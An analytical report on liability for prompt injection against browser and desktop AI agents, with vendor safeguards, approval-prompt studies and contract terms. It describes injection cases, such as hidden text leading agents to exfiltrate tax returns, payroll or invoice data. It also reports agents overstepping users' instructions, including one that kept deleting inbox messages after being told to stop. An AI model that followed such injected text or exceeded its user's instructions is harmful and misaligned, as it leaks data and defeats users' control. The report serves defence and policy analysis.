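In its August 2025 pilot, Anthropic blocked the agent from financial services, adult content and pirated content. It still blocks the last two, but the agent can now use financial sites if the user gives permission. There is a reasonable case for the change, since someone may want help finding a bank statement, and Anthropic forbids the agent to make payments or trades. But an attacker may be more interested in the account details on the page than in making a payment, and users who grant permission no longer have the block to protect them from that.

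The agent in the side panel also now screens and approves most of its own actions by default (see the later section on approval prompts). Anthropic has therefore used some of the improvement in safety to let the agent do more with less supervision. This makes the agent more useful, but even if each attack is less likely to succeed, losses may not fall if the agent also visits more sites and handles more valuable information.

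The responsibility clause is worded identically in the 31 October and 21 November 2026 versions of Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, although Anthropic edited other parts of the page in between. One edit added that Anthropic can keep a copy of a screenshot from the agent's automatic safety check, which could become evidence in a dispute. Both versions give the 0.08% figure and date from more than a year after the pilot, so they don't show whether the clause was different when the rate was 11.2%. But even with a rate below 0.1%, Anthropic has not taken responsibility for the attacks that still succeed.

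### Google's auto browse

Google's wording is harsher. The July 2026 version of Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* makes users responsible for Gemini's actions during a task, "including mistakes and unexpected results like purchases". It also lists "completing a purchase or ordering something without your permission" among the mistakes Gemini might make. Together, these statements make users responsible for purchases they did not permit, and leave less room than Anthropic's clause for arguing that a hijacked agent was not acting for the user.

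Google's engineers have nevertheless done much to make such purchases unlikely. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks each action the main model (the planner) proposes before the browser carries it out. The critic receives a description of the action but not the raw content of the page, so an attacker can't use hidden text to influence it directly. If the action doesn't serve the user's goal, the critic vetoes it and the planner has to revise its plan. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

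In the laptop battery example, the critic should veto a $900 laptop because the user asked for a battery. It would probably have more trouble with an attack that steers the agent to a fake battery at a believable price, because the user did want to buy a battery and the evidence that something is wrong may be on the page, which the critic doesn't see. Isolation protects the critic from manipulation, but it also deprives it of context, as Parker acknowledged.

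Other defences limit what a hijacked agent can do. Google designed Chrome to confine the agent to sites relevant to the task, and to let it read all of them but click and type on only some. The first version used a simpler scheme without that distinction. When the model writes a web address itself, a fixed check allows only known public ones, since an attacker could otherwise have the agent hide private data in a link. Chrome asks the user before the agent visits listed sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. Before a purchase, the agent "will try to pause" for permission or ask the user to complete the step.

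Google tests these defences with automated attackers that build hostile websites, and its engineers use the attacks' success rate to judge each change to the system. Parker's post does not include that rate. Google also offers researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach, which is a good incentive to find flaws but does not compensate users who have already lost money because of one.

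Google tells users that monitoring their tasks is the most important way to protect against risk, and that its safeguards aren't meant to replace monitoring. This advice is hard to follow at the volume Google allows. Subscribers to the most expensive plan can request up to 200 multi-step tasks a day and run several at once. If each took five minutes, watching all 200 one after another would take nearly 17 hours. Even a user who watched every step would see what the agent did only after it acted, which may be too late if it has sent a private document to a website.

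Google is not consistent across its products. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, the March 2026 help page for a separate agent, stresses supervision just as much but has no sentence making users responsible for purchases. That agent can also prepare orders and use websites where the user is signed in. The pages may differ because they were written at different times, and users would be taking a risk if they read the omission as a promise that Google will pay.

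### Willison's objection and the use of a published rate

When Anthropic announced its pilot, Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025). He credited Anthropic with the most open-eyed approach he had seen, but had trouble imagining how releasing such agents could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. He also thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about the risk.

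The later results largely answer the first objection. According to The Decoder's account of the Opus 5 system card, no browser attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, and Fable 5.1 has since matched that on its own set of 110. An agent that resists every attack in such a test is far safer than one that falls for one in nine. It still doesn't meet Willison's standard of complete reliability, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it does. Better results also don't answer his point about users' decisions. They make a bad decision less likely to end in a loss, but users are no better able to spot an attack, and they now have to decide whether to let the agent onto their bank's website.

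A published rate can help with some choices. The results for Fable 5.1 give users a good reason to keep the safeguards on, and Opus 4.5's failure against newer attacks is a reason not to stay on an old model. A company's security team can also limit the agent to approved sites and run its own tests. Someone using the agent at home can do little with the difference between 0.5% and 0.08%, because they don't know how many attacks to expect.

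The security company Gray Swan runs a test that compares vendors' models, based on attacks from public contests. Anthropic reports that after 15 attempts, attackers had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. For most of the others, the figure was between 24% and 53%. These results are useful to a developer choosing a model, but the test covers coding, tool use and the operation of graphical interfaces, and does not measure auto browse with Google's critic in place. A customer choosing between the two browser agents therefore has detailed figures for Claude in Chrome and none for auto browse, and is responsible for the agent's actions either way.

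Anthropic can do more with the rate than its customers can, because it could combine the rate with its monitoring data to estimate users' likely losses and roughly what it would cost Anthropic to cover them. The lower the true rate, the less that coverage would cost.

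## Microsoft: an opt-in warning for agents in Windows

Microsoft's agent for Windows works on files stored on a person's computer, as well as on websites. When Microsoft began testing the agent in November 2025, it kept the feature off by default, let only an administrator turn it on, and warned that malicious text in a document could lead to stolen data or malware. This was a cautious way to release a risky product, but customers still had to decide whether to accept a risk that few of them could assess, and one administrator could accept it for everyone who used the computer.

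### From the announcement to the December revision

Microsoft announced the agent, Copilot Actions, on 16 October 2025. It clicks, types and scrolls through a person's programs to do jobs such as sorting holiday photos or pulling information from PDFs. *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) warned about cross-prompt injection, Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection. The first version of Microsoft's support page, *Experimental agentic features*, had no such warning. It described the design and said that instructions for turning the feature on would follow.

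On 17 November Microsoft began sending Copilot Actions to Windows Insiders outside the European Economic Area. Insiders are volunteers who test unfinished versions of Windows, and Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) asked them to monitor the agent's work closely. The same day, Microsoft updated the support page to warn of data theft and malware and to recommend that people "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications outlined on this page". Microsoft has since replaced that sentence, but Brink's *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11*, posted on a forum for Windows users, preserves it.

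The warning attracted far more attention than the feature, which hardly worked yet. Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users* reported that no AI apps supported the feature yet. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Agent feature* (2025) described turning on the setting and finding that it did nothing useful.

The support page also caused alarm about personal files. It said that once the setting was on, Windows would give an agent read and write access to six folders when the agent needed them: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Windows Latest took this to mean access by default and asked Microsoft about it. On 5 December, Microsoft revised the page to explain that an agent must ask first, according to Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025).

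Windows Latest called the revision a clarification, but Microsoft seems to have changed the product too, since the permission request exists only in preview builds 26100.7344 and later. The revision also resolved a contradiction in the October announcement. Microsoft had promised there that an agent would get only the resources a user explicitly granted, "like your local files", but then said that the agent would have access to some local folders anyway during the preview.

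### The old wording and the new

Microsoft's current support page, *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), is marked as last revised on 5 December and keeps most of the November text.

| | November 2025 | Current page |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Off | Off |
| Who can turn it on | An administrator, for all users | An administrator, for all users |
| Dangers named | Data theft, malware | Data theft, malware |
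| Advice | Enable only if you understand the security implications | Read the information and understand the security implications |
| Access to the six folders | Windows grants it when an agent needs it | In newer builds, Windows asks first, and users can set a rule for each agent |

Microsoft has since softened its advice. In November, it clearly told anyone who didn't understand the security implications not to use the feature, which would have covered most people with a home computer. On the current page, it asks users to read and understand the information, but gives no advice to those who read it and still don't understand.

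Microsoft also now describes the setting as "a security feature" with no AI capabilities of its own, a description missing from the text that Brink copied. This is accurate in a narrow sense, because the setting creates the enclosed space in which agents run. But users could easily conclude that turning it on makes the computer safer, when in practice it lets agents start working on it.

The folder section still contains the old statement that Windows grants access when the setting is on, followed by the newer one that Windows asks for consent. People deciding whether to trust an agent with their documents shouldn't have to infer that the second statement applies to newer builds.

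### What Microsoft built

The protections in the preview limit the damage a hijacked agent can do, and mostly don't depend on the user noticing anything.

- A separate account. The agent runs under its own standard Windows account, without administrator rights. A user can share files with it in the same way as with a relative or colleague who has an account on the computer.
- A separate session. The agent works in an "agent workspace" with its own desktop, and has only a limited view of what the user is doing.
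- Limited folders. Apart from the six personal folders, the agent can reach only places open to every account on the computer, unless the user grants more.
- Records. Windows attributes what the agent does to the agent's own identity. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) explains that this lets a company's IT staff tell an agent's actions from an employee's.
- Signing. A trusted source must sign any agent that integrates with Windows, so Microsoft can block one that turns out to be malicious.

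Signing helps against a malicious agent but not against a legitimate one that follows an attacker's instructions. The other measures help in that case, but only partly. Suppose a user asks Copilot Actions to extract the figures from a supplier's PDF, and the file contains hidden instructions to upload last year's tax return to a website. The agent can't see the user's open windows or change system files. But if the user has given it access to the six folders, the tax return is probably in one of them. The agent can also use web applications, so the attack could succeed without breaking out of the workspace.

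This also limits the value of Microsoft's October promise to defend the workspace's security boundaries under its long-standing rules for fixing vulnerabilities. Those rules would presumably cover an agent that escapes from its session, but it is less clear that they would cover one that stays inside and misuses a folder the user opened to it.

Microsoft chose a lighter form of isolation than Windows Sandbox, an older feature for running untrusted programs. Sandbox uses a virtual machine with its own kernel (the core of the operating system), has no access to personal files, and deletes everything when the user closes it. Microsoft says the agent workspace is more efficient for common operations. Some loss of isolation was unavoidable, because an agent can't organise a person's files without access to them. The decision to bundle the six folders together is more questionable. A user can grant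 access to one agent and refuse another, but can't share Documents without also sharing Pictures. A permanent permission for all six folders meets none of the criteria Microsoft sets on its support page, which says an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound".

The records may matter most after a loss. If a payment or deletion is logged under the agent's identity, an employee can show that they didn't do it themselves. But a customer who was harmed would most need to prove whose instructions the agent was following, and the log would not necessarily include that.

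### What Microsoft asked of the customer

Microsoft left the customer to read the warning, decide whether the benefits justified the risk, choose which agents could use the folders, and monitor what they did. Copilot Actions may also ask for approval before a sensitive step. An agent can use any program available to all accounts, so a customer who wanted tighter limits could install programs for particular users only.

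It is reasonable to ask users to restrict folders, since only they know what is in them. Asking for close monitoring is harder to justify, for the same reason as with OpenAI's dots. Microsoft presents the workspace as a place where agents complete tasks in the background while people keep using the computer. The folder requests also have a weakness, since a user who tires of them can choose "Allow always". The section on approval prompts covers how quickly people stop reading such requests.

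Like OpenAI with its labels, Microsoft names the danger on its support page without saying how likely an attack is to succeed.

### One administrator's choice

Only an administrator can turn on the setting, but it then applies to every user of the computer, including other administrators. Requiring an administrator is sensible because it stops a child, a temporary worker or malware with ordinary privileges from enabling agents. It also means most of the people affected on a shared computer never see the warning.

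For example, three people might share a computer in a small accountancy office. The owner, who is the administrator, reads the support page and turns the setting on. A part-time bookkeeper asks Copilot to work through some invoices and allows it access to the folders, one of which contains the payroll. If an invoice carries hidden instructions and the agent sends the payroll to an attacker, the loss falls on both the owner's business and the employees whose salaries and bank details have leaked. The owner accepted the general risk, but the bookkeeper may not have read about it before allowing access, and the other employees did not agree to the setting or the folder access.

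The December revision reduced this problem. Under the November description, the administrator's decision appeared to give agents access to the folders of anyone who later used one. The revision adds a second decision, presumably made by whoever is using the agent at the time. This protects someone who never uses agents and keeps their files in their own locked profile, but not files in shared locations such as the public user profile, which agent accounts can read without requesting permission, or information about other people that the user keeps in their own folders.

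In a large organisation, the person who makes the decision usually works for the business that would bear much of the loss, and has better tools for deciding. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) announced policies that let IT departments enable or disable agent workspaces centrally. According to Microsoft's *Policy CSP WindowsAI*, a company can also force agent connectors, the links through which agents use Windows programs, on or off, or leave the choice to users. These policies cover the Enterprise and Education editions of Windows but not Pro, the edition that a small firm is likely to have. A firm like the accountancy office therefore has to rely on the setting on each computer and trust its administrators.

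### Objections to the warning, and the case for it

Windows Latest called the feature a potential "security disaster". *Microsoft's new agentic AI features introduce new security risks*, published by Tom's Hardware, describes several warning signs despite the restrictions. It's FOSS objected that even with the safeguards, people would be giving access to their personal files to a system that can make things up.

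A more basic complaint is that ordinary users can't understand the warning well enough to act on it. One member of the forum where Brink posted the instructions wondered what "agent" and "agentic" meant, and another thought Microsoft's language would baffle the average user. A third replied that the opt-in screen links to an explanation. A few forum posts are weak evidence, but these people were interested enough in Windows to read about an experimental setting. If some of them couldn't follow the terms, many home users would struggle with "cross-prompt injection".

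After a loss, Microsoft could also point to the warning and to the administrator's choice to enable the feature, but it would be unfair to conclude that this was the warning's main purpose. Unlike Anthropic and Google, Microsoft doesn't say on its support page that users are responsible for everything the agent does. It also removed the sentence that would have helped it most in a dispute. Because of that sentence, anyone who enabled the feature in November had arguably confirmed that they understood the risk.

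The best defence of Microsoft is that Copilot Actions was off by default, so people who never heard of the warning were safe from it unless someone with administrator rights turned it on. Tom's Hardware credited the company for not forcing the feature on anyone, and TechRadar's *Microsoft explains how Windows 11's AI agents will get access* advised readers with any doubts to avoid it. Customers would have been worse off if Microsoft had released the same software without mentioning prompt injection. A disclosure can help people who never read it if someone else uses it to put pressure on the vendor. This one let journalists, who were better placed than most users to assess it, question the folder access, and Microsoft revised its account within three weeks.

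This defence depends on the feature staying off for most people, but Microsoft doesn't want that in the long run. WinFuture's *Windows-Chef* reported in September 2026 that the head of Windows still planned an "agentic" operating system that people and agents can use equally. HotHardware's *Microsoft Warns Windows 11 AI Agents May Hallucinate Or Even Install Malware* pointed out that Windows runs on hundreds of millions of PCs. If agents became an ordinary part of Windows, a warning that works tolerably well for volunteer testers would leave far more people exposed.

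### The position in late 2026

In June 2026 the support page still described the setting as a preview that was off by default, and Microsoft does not appear to have changed the default since. It has said it will add finer security and privacy controls before general release, but has not promised to keep the feature off by default after that.

Microsoft has also been building protections that depend less on the user. Its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers, or MXC, in June. A developer or an IT department lists the files and network destinations that an agent needs, and Windows blocks everything else while the agent runs. In the case of the supplier's PDF, a well-drawn list would stop the upload because it wouldn't include the attacker's website, even if the agent had followed the hidden text and the user wasn't watching. Microsoft also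 said in June that Defender, the antivirus software in Windows, protects all customers, including consumers, against prompt injection in real time, but it did not publish a success rate.

MXC became generally available on 7 October 2026. Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), states the principle that "an agent cannot be its own security authority." In its example, a coding agent updating a website may change the site's code and read the production server's configuration, but Windows stops it from altering the configuration, whatever the model decides. The same limit would apply if an attacker controlled the model's decision.

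This is a better arrangement than a warning, because the people setting the limits know what the agent needs and can set them once for everyone. It moves prevention towards developers and IT departments, much as Microsoft eventually stopped relying on users to judge Office macros. But a developer can still ask for too much access, and an attacker can misuse whatever access is granted. Not every agent uses MXC, either. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reported in October that OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot supported it, while support in Anthropic's Claude Code was still to come. Policies for managing the containers through Intune, Microsoft's tool for managing company computers, were also due "soon". Home users have no IT department, so they depend on the developer to set good limits.

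According to Millward, Microsoft also plans to let Copilot organise files, troubleshoot the PC and carry out workflows, using features the company expected to start releasing in the following months. *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence* (2026), the company's overview of these plans, says Copilot will act on the user's behalf "with your permission". The user will therefore still have to decide what to allow, even where Windows enforces the limits.

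## Approval prompts: what clicking "yes" can and cannot do

Most agents, like Copilot, get the user's permission through approval prompts. A prompt can stop an attack that has got past every other defence, but only if the user notices something wrong. When Anthropic tested this, paid testers caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. Anthropic has since automated most of these decisions, but users remain responsible for what the agent does.

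### A pause and a record

An agent acts by sending a request to another program, for example to send an email or delete a file. In a product with approval prompts, the software around the model holds the request until the user answers. This protects the user even if an attacker has taken over the model, because the model can't release the request itself. Telling an agent in the chat to ask first protects the user much less. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

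The click also leaves a record. If a log shows that a user approved a $900 payment at 10:42, the vendor or the bank can use it as evidence that the user authorised the payment. But the log can't show whether the user read or understood the request, so its value as evidence depends on the conditions in which the user clicked.

A prompt gives real protection if the user can see what the agent is about to do, understands the consequences, has time to think, and gets few enough prompts to keep paying attention. Many products don't even show the action clearly. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in working products display a raw command on a single line, and a bare "Allow this action?" leaves the user more or less guessing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Weak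 user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt gave the command but not its effect on the files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, since the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

Even a clear prompt may not help the user catch a harmful action, because the action can look harmless without the steps that led to it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user would have no reason to refuse without knowing how the agent made the file.

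The team tested four designs of prompt on 80 volunteers. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt displayed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
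| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be chance, because only 20 people tested each design. Even with the best design, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. They may also have been more suspicious than usual, because half the requests they saw were harmful.

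### What browser warnings taught

Browser makers faced a similar problem long before there were agents. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to 25.4 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Many heeded them, although earlier laboratory studies had suggested that hardly anyone would. The share of warnings people clicked through ranged from 7.2% for Firefox's malware warnings to 70.2% for Chrome's warnings that it could not verify a website's security certificate.

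Some people who clicked through may have been right to do so. Malware warnings were almost always correct, but certificate warnings often resulted from a harmless mistake by the website's owner. Akhawe and Felt therefore accept that a person who clicks through has either ignored the warning or made an informed choice.

They also found signs of fatigue. The most common certificate error in Chrome accounted for 56% of these warnings, and people clicked through it 81.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for expired certificates. About half of those click-throughs came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Requiring more clicks did little to help. In Firefox, 84% of people who made the first two clicks needed to get past the certificate warning also made the third. Better wording and layout did help. After Google redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, the share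 of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

Approval prompts for agents are at a disadvantage compared with browser warnings. A browser displays a warning only when it has detected a possible problem, so the warning's appearance is itself a reason for caution. A conventional approval prompt appears before every action of a certain type and looks the same whether the action is routine or disastrous.

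### People supervising agents

Yan had 113 people in the United States who did not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to review every action and approved 40% of the seven. For a second group, a model handled the routine actions and referred the rest to participants, including all seven that overstepped. This group answered fewer prompts but still approved 46% of the seven.

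A third group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This postponed the decision until the agent asked, and they then approved 67% of the actions that overstepped. People in all three groups felt similarly in control.

These were not attacks, no real money was at stake, and some people may have been glad of the extra help. In the first group, for example, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 35% let it read private messages. The result still matters for disputes about responsibility. The agent carried out 148 overstepping actions for the third group, and a log would contain the user's approval for 133 of them (90%). A vendor could point to those approvals even though the users had asked for none of the actions.

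People do no better at noticing an actual compromise. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that only 8.6% of 303 people realised their agent had been compromised. It also found that warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and were easy to check.

Anthropic ran the largest test, on its coding agent Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers doing coding work. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

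The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers at work may do better. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing the prompts. But neither point explains the decline during a session, since the testers had as little to lose at the start as at the end. The decline fits interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), where software practitioners said that how closely they monitored an agent depended on time and fatigue, as well as on how risky the task felt and how much they trusted the agent.

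### What an approval rate can't prove

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. The figure was 93% in March 2026. Neither figure is strong evidence of this on its own, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

Anthropic adds that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work. This shows they are willing to say no. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command, and many rejections may just be requests for a better plan.

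Experienced users may also supervise differently. The Decoder reported on an earlier Anthropic study in which the share of sessions with full automatic approval rose from about 20% among new users to more than 40% among experienced ones. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some had apparently stopped checking every step and instead intervened when something looked wrong. That is a reasonable way to correct a coding mistake, but it comes too late if an attacker has already received the data.

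The same difficulty arises in *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As the 400 reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, and they wrote 22% fewer comments. The reviewers may have become careless, or they may have learned that the code was usually good. Yu and colleagues favour the first explanation because of the drop in comments, but they had no measure of the code's quality and could not rule out the second.

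A company that relies on human approval can test whether that approval works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long people take to respond, how often they edit or reject a request, and whether the prompt displays the consequences. It also recommends adding test requests that contain a serious error and are blocked from running even if someone approves them. Anthropic's swapped command was a test of this kind, and is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 97%.

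### One harmful request in a hundred

Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a day, and one of those requests is harmful. A user who rejects only that one approves 99% of requests, while a user who never looks approves 100%. Their approval rates are almost identical, but the second user allows an attack every day.

The share of harmful requests that the user or system catches matters far more. The table applies several detection rates to a month of 20 working days. These rates come from tests that used different kinds of harmful request, so the comparison is rough.

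| Who or what checks the requests | Harmful requests caught | Expected number let through in 20 days | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 19.0 | Over 99% |
| Anthropic's testers overall | 13.6% | 17.3 | Over 99% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, short description | 45% | 11.0 | Over 99% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, consequence stated | 75.8% | 4.8 | Over 99% |
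| Anthropic's automatic check | 89% | 2.2 | 90% |
| A hypothetical check | 99% | 0.2 | 18% |

Most people will face far fewer than one harmful request a day. If they faced only one a year, the chance of a loss that year would be 86% with the testers' overall detection rate and 11% with the automatic check.

Careful review is also too slow and error-prone for most people to put up with for long. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers needed 33 seconds per request with the best design, and at that rate 100 requests a day would take 55 minutes. A user who refused harmless requests as often as the volunteers did would also block about 14 legitimate actions a day.

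An agent could ask less often instead. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents that paused at a few calculated points in a task. Participants finished 13.5% faster than with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred the pauses. The method works well for the agent's own mistakes, which the user can find and undo at the next pause, but an attacker could do harm with a single action between pauses.

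### From the user's click to the vendor's check

Anthropic released its automatic check for Claude Code as a preview in March 2026 and began making it the default for individual and team subscribers on 14 August. On 22 October it announced the same default for most of its other apps.

In Claude's browser side panel, users can now choose between three modes. Under "Manually approve", they review every action. Under "Automatically approve", Claude screens each action itself, carries out those it considers lower-risk, and blocks or pauses the rest. This mode is the default where the panel runs on Anthropic's newer Cowork system. Under "Skip all approvals", nothing checks the actions. Cowork's automatic mode doesn't screen tools the user has set to "Always allow", except those their makers have marked as destructive. Permanently deleting a file still requires the user's explicit permission.

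Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the check works in the coding agent. One filter scans incoming content for attacks and adds a warning if it finds one. A separate model judges the riskier actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but, like the critic in Google's auto browse, not the raw content the agent has read. It also doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so a hijacked agent can't use them to justify an action. The browser version can also see the latest screenshot, which exposes it to whatever is on the page.

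In Anthropic's experiment, the check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. It blocked 89% of them, including 800 that a tester had approved, while testers caught only six that the check missed. When Hossain and colleagues let software enforce the user's instructions without a human reviewer, the share of harmful actions that went through fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

But in a harder test in March, Anthropic's check missed more, letting through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic wrote at the time that the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and that someone who carefully approves every action would arguably be worse off with it. Its August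 comparison was with the average user, who is less careful.

Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 prompt injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models with the check on, and only 0.09% succeeded with all permission checks off, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. The benefit of screening was clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where automatic review cut the success rate from 19.0% to 5.8%. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

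If the check blocks a harmful action, the protection holds, but if it prompts the user instead, the result again depends on a click. Suppose the check flagged 89% of harmful actions and referred them all to users, who approved 46% of them, as Yan's second group did. Only 48% of the harmful actions would then be stopped. Claude Code usually tries a safer route after a block, but it sometimes prompts the user for approval.

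### Who answers for an automatic approval

Anthropic's responsibility clause treats a harmful action the same way whether the user or the automatic check approved it. If the user approved it, the vendor can at least point to that decision. If the check did, the user made no decision about that action, and the record shows that the vendor's own system allowed it.

Anthropic can defend this on the grounds that the user chose the task and the sites, and can switch to manual approval at any time. Anthropic also warns that "no mode replaces your judgment" and advises users to watch closely, or consider approving manually, when the work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. A user who ignored that advice and let the agent use a company's bank account unsupervised would have a weak complaint.

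For ordinary tasks the defence is less convincing, because Anthropic's own experiment suggests that the average user would catch far less by switching to manual approval. It is hard to call users careless for keeping a default that the vendor recommends as safer. They also can't easily judge the check for themselves. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in transparency and user control.

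The experiment could even help a user who approved an attack by hand. If Anthropic cited the click as proof of consent, the user could point to Anthropic's own published evidence that people approve most dangerous commands, especially after many prompts. Anthropic could fairly reply that an average doesn't show whether this user read this prompt, but the log doesn't show that either.

If vendors had to pay whenever no human approved the action, a vendor could escape liability by bringing back prompts for everything. This would improve the vendor's record but leave its customers less protected.

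A better test is whether the user had a real chance to notice the problem. The purchase screen in ChatGPT Wallet passes that test fairly well, because the total is hard to miss and the screen appears only when the user is buying something. A customer who approved the $900 laptop there can reasonably bear some of the blame. Someone who approved a one-line command after 60 harmless ones had much less chance to notice, and a user whose agent acted on an automatic approval had none.

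## Businesses that build on the models: contracts, tool protocols and rejected reports

A business that builds on a vendor's model has at least two contracts, while a person who runs an agent at home usually has one. The business's contract with the vendor limits how much it can recover after an attack, but its own customers may be able to claim the full loss from it.

Suppose a software company sells property managers an agent that reads tenants' emails and books repairs. The company is the developer and pays a vendor $60,000 a year for the model. The property managers are the deployers. An email with hidden instructions makes the agent send thousands of tenancy files, including bank details, to an attacker. The property managers have no contract with the vendor, so they seek compensation from the software company, which then tries to recover what it can from the vendor.

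A business that buys an agent will probably recover very little if the agent causes it a loss. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for such buyers, explains that under many technology contracts the customer bears the risk of what an agent does, possibly even if the customer configured it correctly.

### What vendors promise to businesses

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain almost no promises about the product. Anthropic warrants that it has the authority to enter the contract and that doing so doesn't break its corporate rules. It supplies the services "as is" and makes the customer responsible for evaluating the model's outputs, including deciding where a person should review them.

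In its services agreement of May 2025, OpenAI went a little further and warranted that its services would work broadly as its documentation describes. That warranty could help a business if a feature never worked properly, but it is less useful after a prompt injection. The agreement defines documentation to include any documentation that OpenAI makes public, so OpenAI could argue that its public warnings about prompt injection are part of how it describes the services.

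OpenAI also promised to follow a published set of security measures. If it broke that promise, the customer could claim indirect losses, such as lost profits, but only up to the liability cap. A successful attack would not prove that OpenAI had broken the promise, since it could follow every measure and still supply a model that an attacker can fool. According to ConductAtlas (2026), OpenAI has since revised the agreement, effective 1 January 2026, so these terms may differ from those in a business's current contract.

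| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None; "as is" | Matches the documentation; otherwise "as is" |
| Claims the vendor covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Claims the customer covers | Those related to inputs and data it provides, or to use that breaks certain rules | Those related to its applications or content, or to use that breaks the agreement |
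| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Amount paid in the 12 months before the event |
| Exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, fees owed |

The software company's promise to indemnify the vendor could cost it more than the liability cap saves the vendor. Anthropic's indemnity clause is narrower than Secure Agentics suggested. It covers only inputs, other data the customer provides, and use that breaks Anthropic's rules. It may still apply to a hijacked agent. Anthropic could argue that the attacker's email was the customer's input because the company's software submitted it to the model, and the leaked files were also the customer's data.

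OpenAI's wording is clearer, because it covers any third-party claim related to an application the customer built on its API. If tenants sued OpenAI over the leak, OpenAI could ask the software company to pay. Both vendors exempt indemnities from the liability cap, so the contract doesn't limit what the company might owe, though it normally limits the vendor's liability for the same breach.

### Why a copyright indemnity doesn't cover a hijacked agent

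AI vendors accept one large risk for their customers, copyright infringement. If a publisher sues a software company because the vendor's model copied a protected article, the vendor will usually defend the case and pay any damages. This protection generally doesn't cover security failures, though a business that reads "we indemnify our customers" in a sales presentation might assume it does.

But the indemnity covers only claims of intellectual property infringement, and tenants whose bank details leaked would sue over privacy or negligence. It also covers only claims by outsiders, so the software company would have to pay its own investigators and absorb the loss of customers who left.

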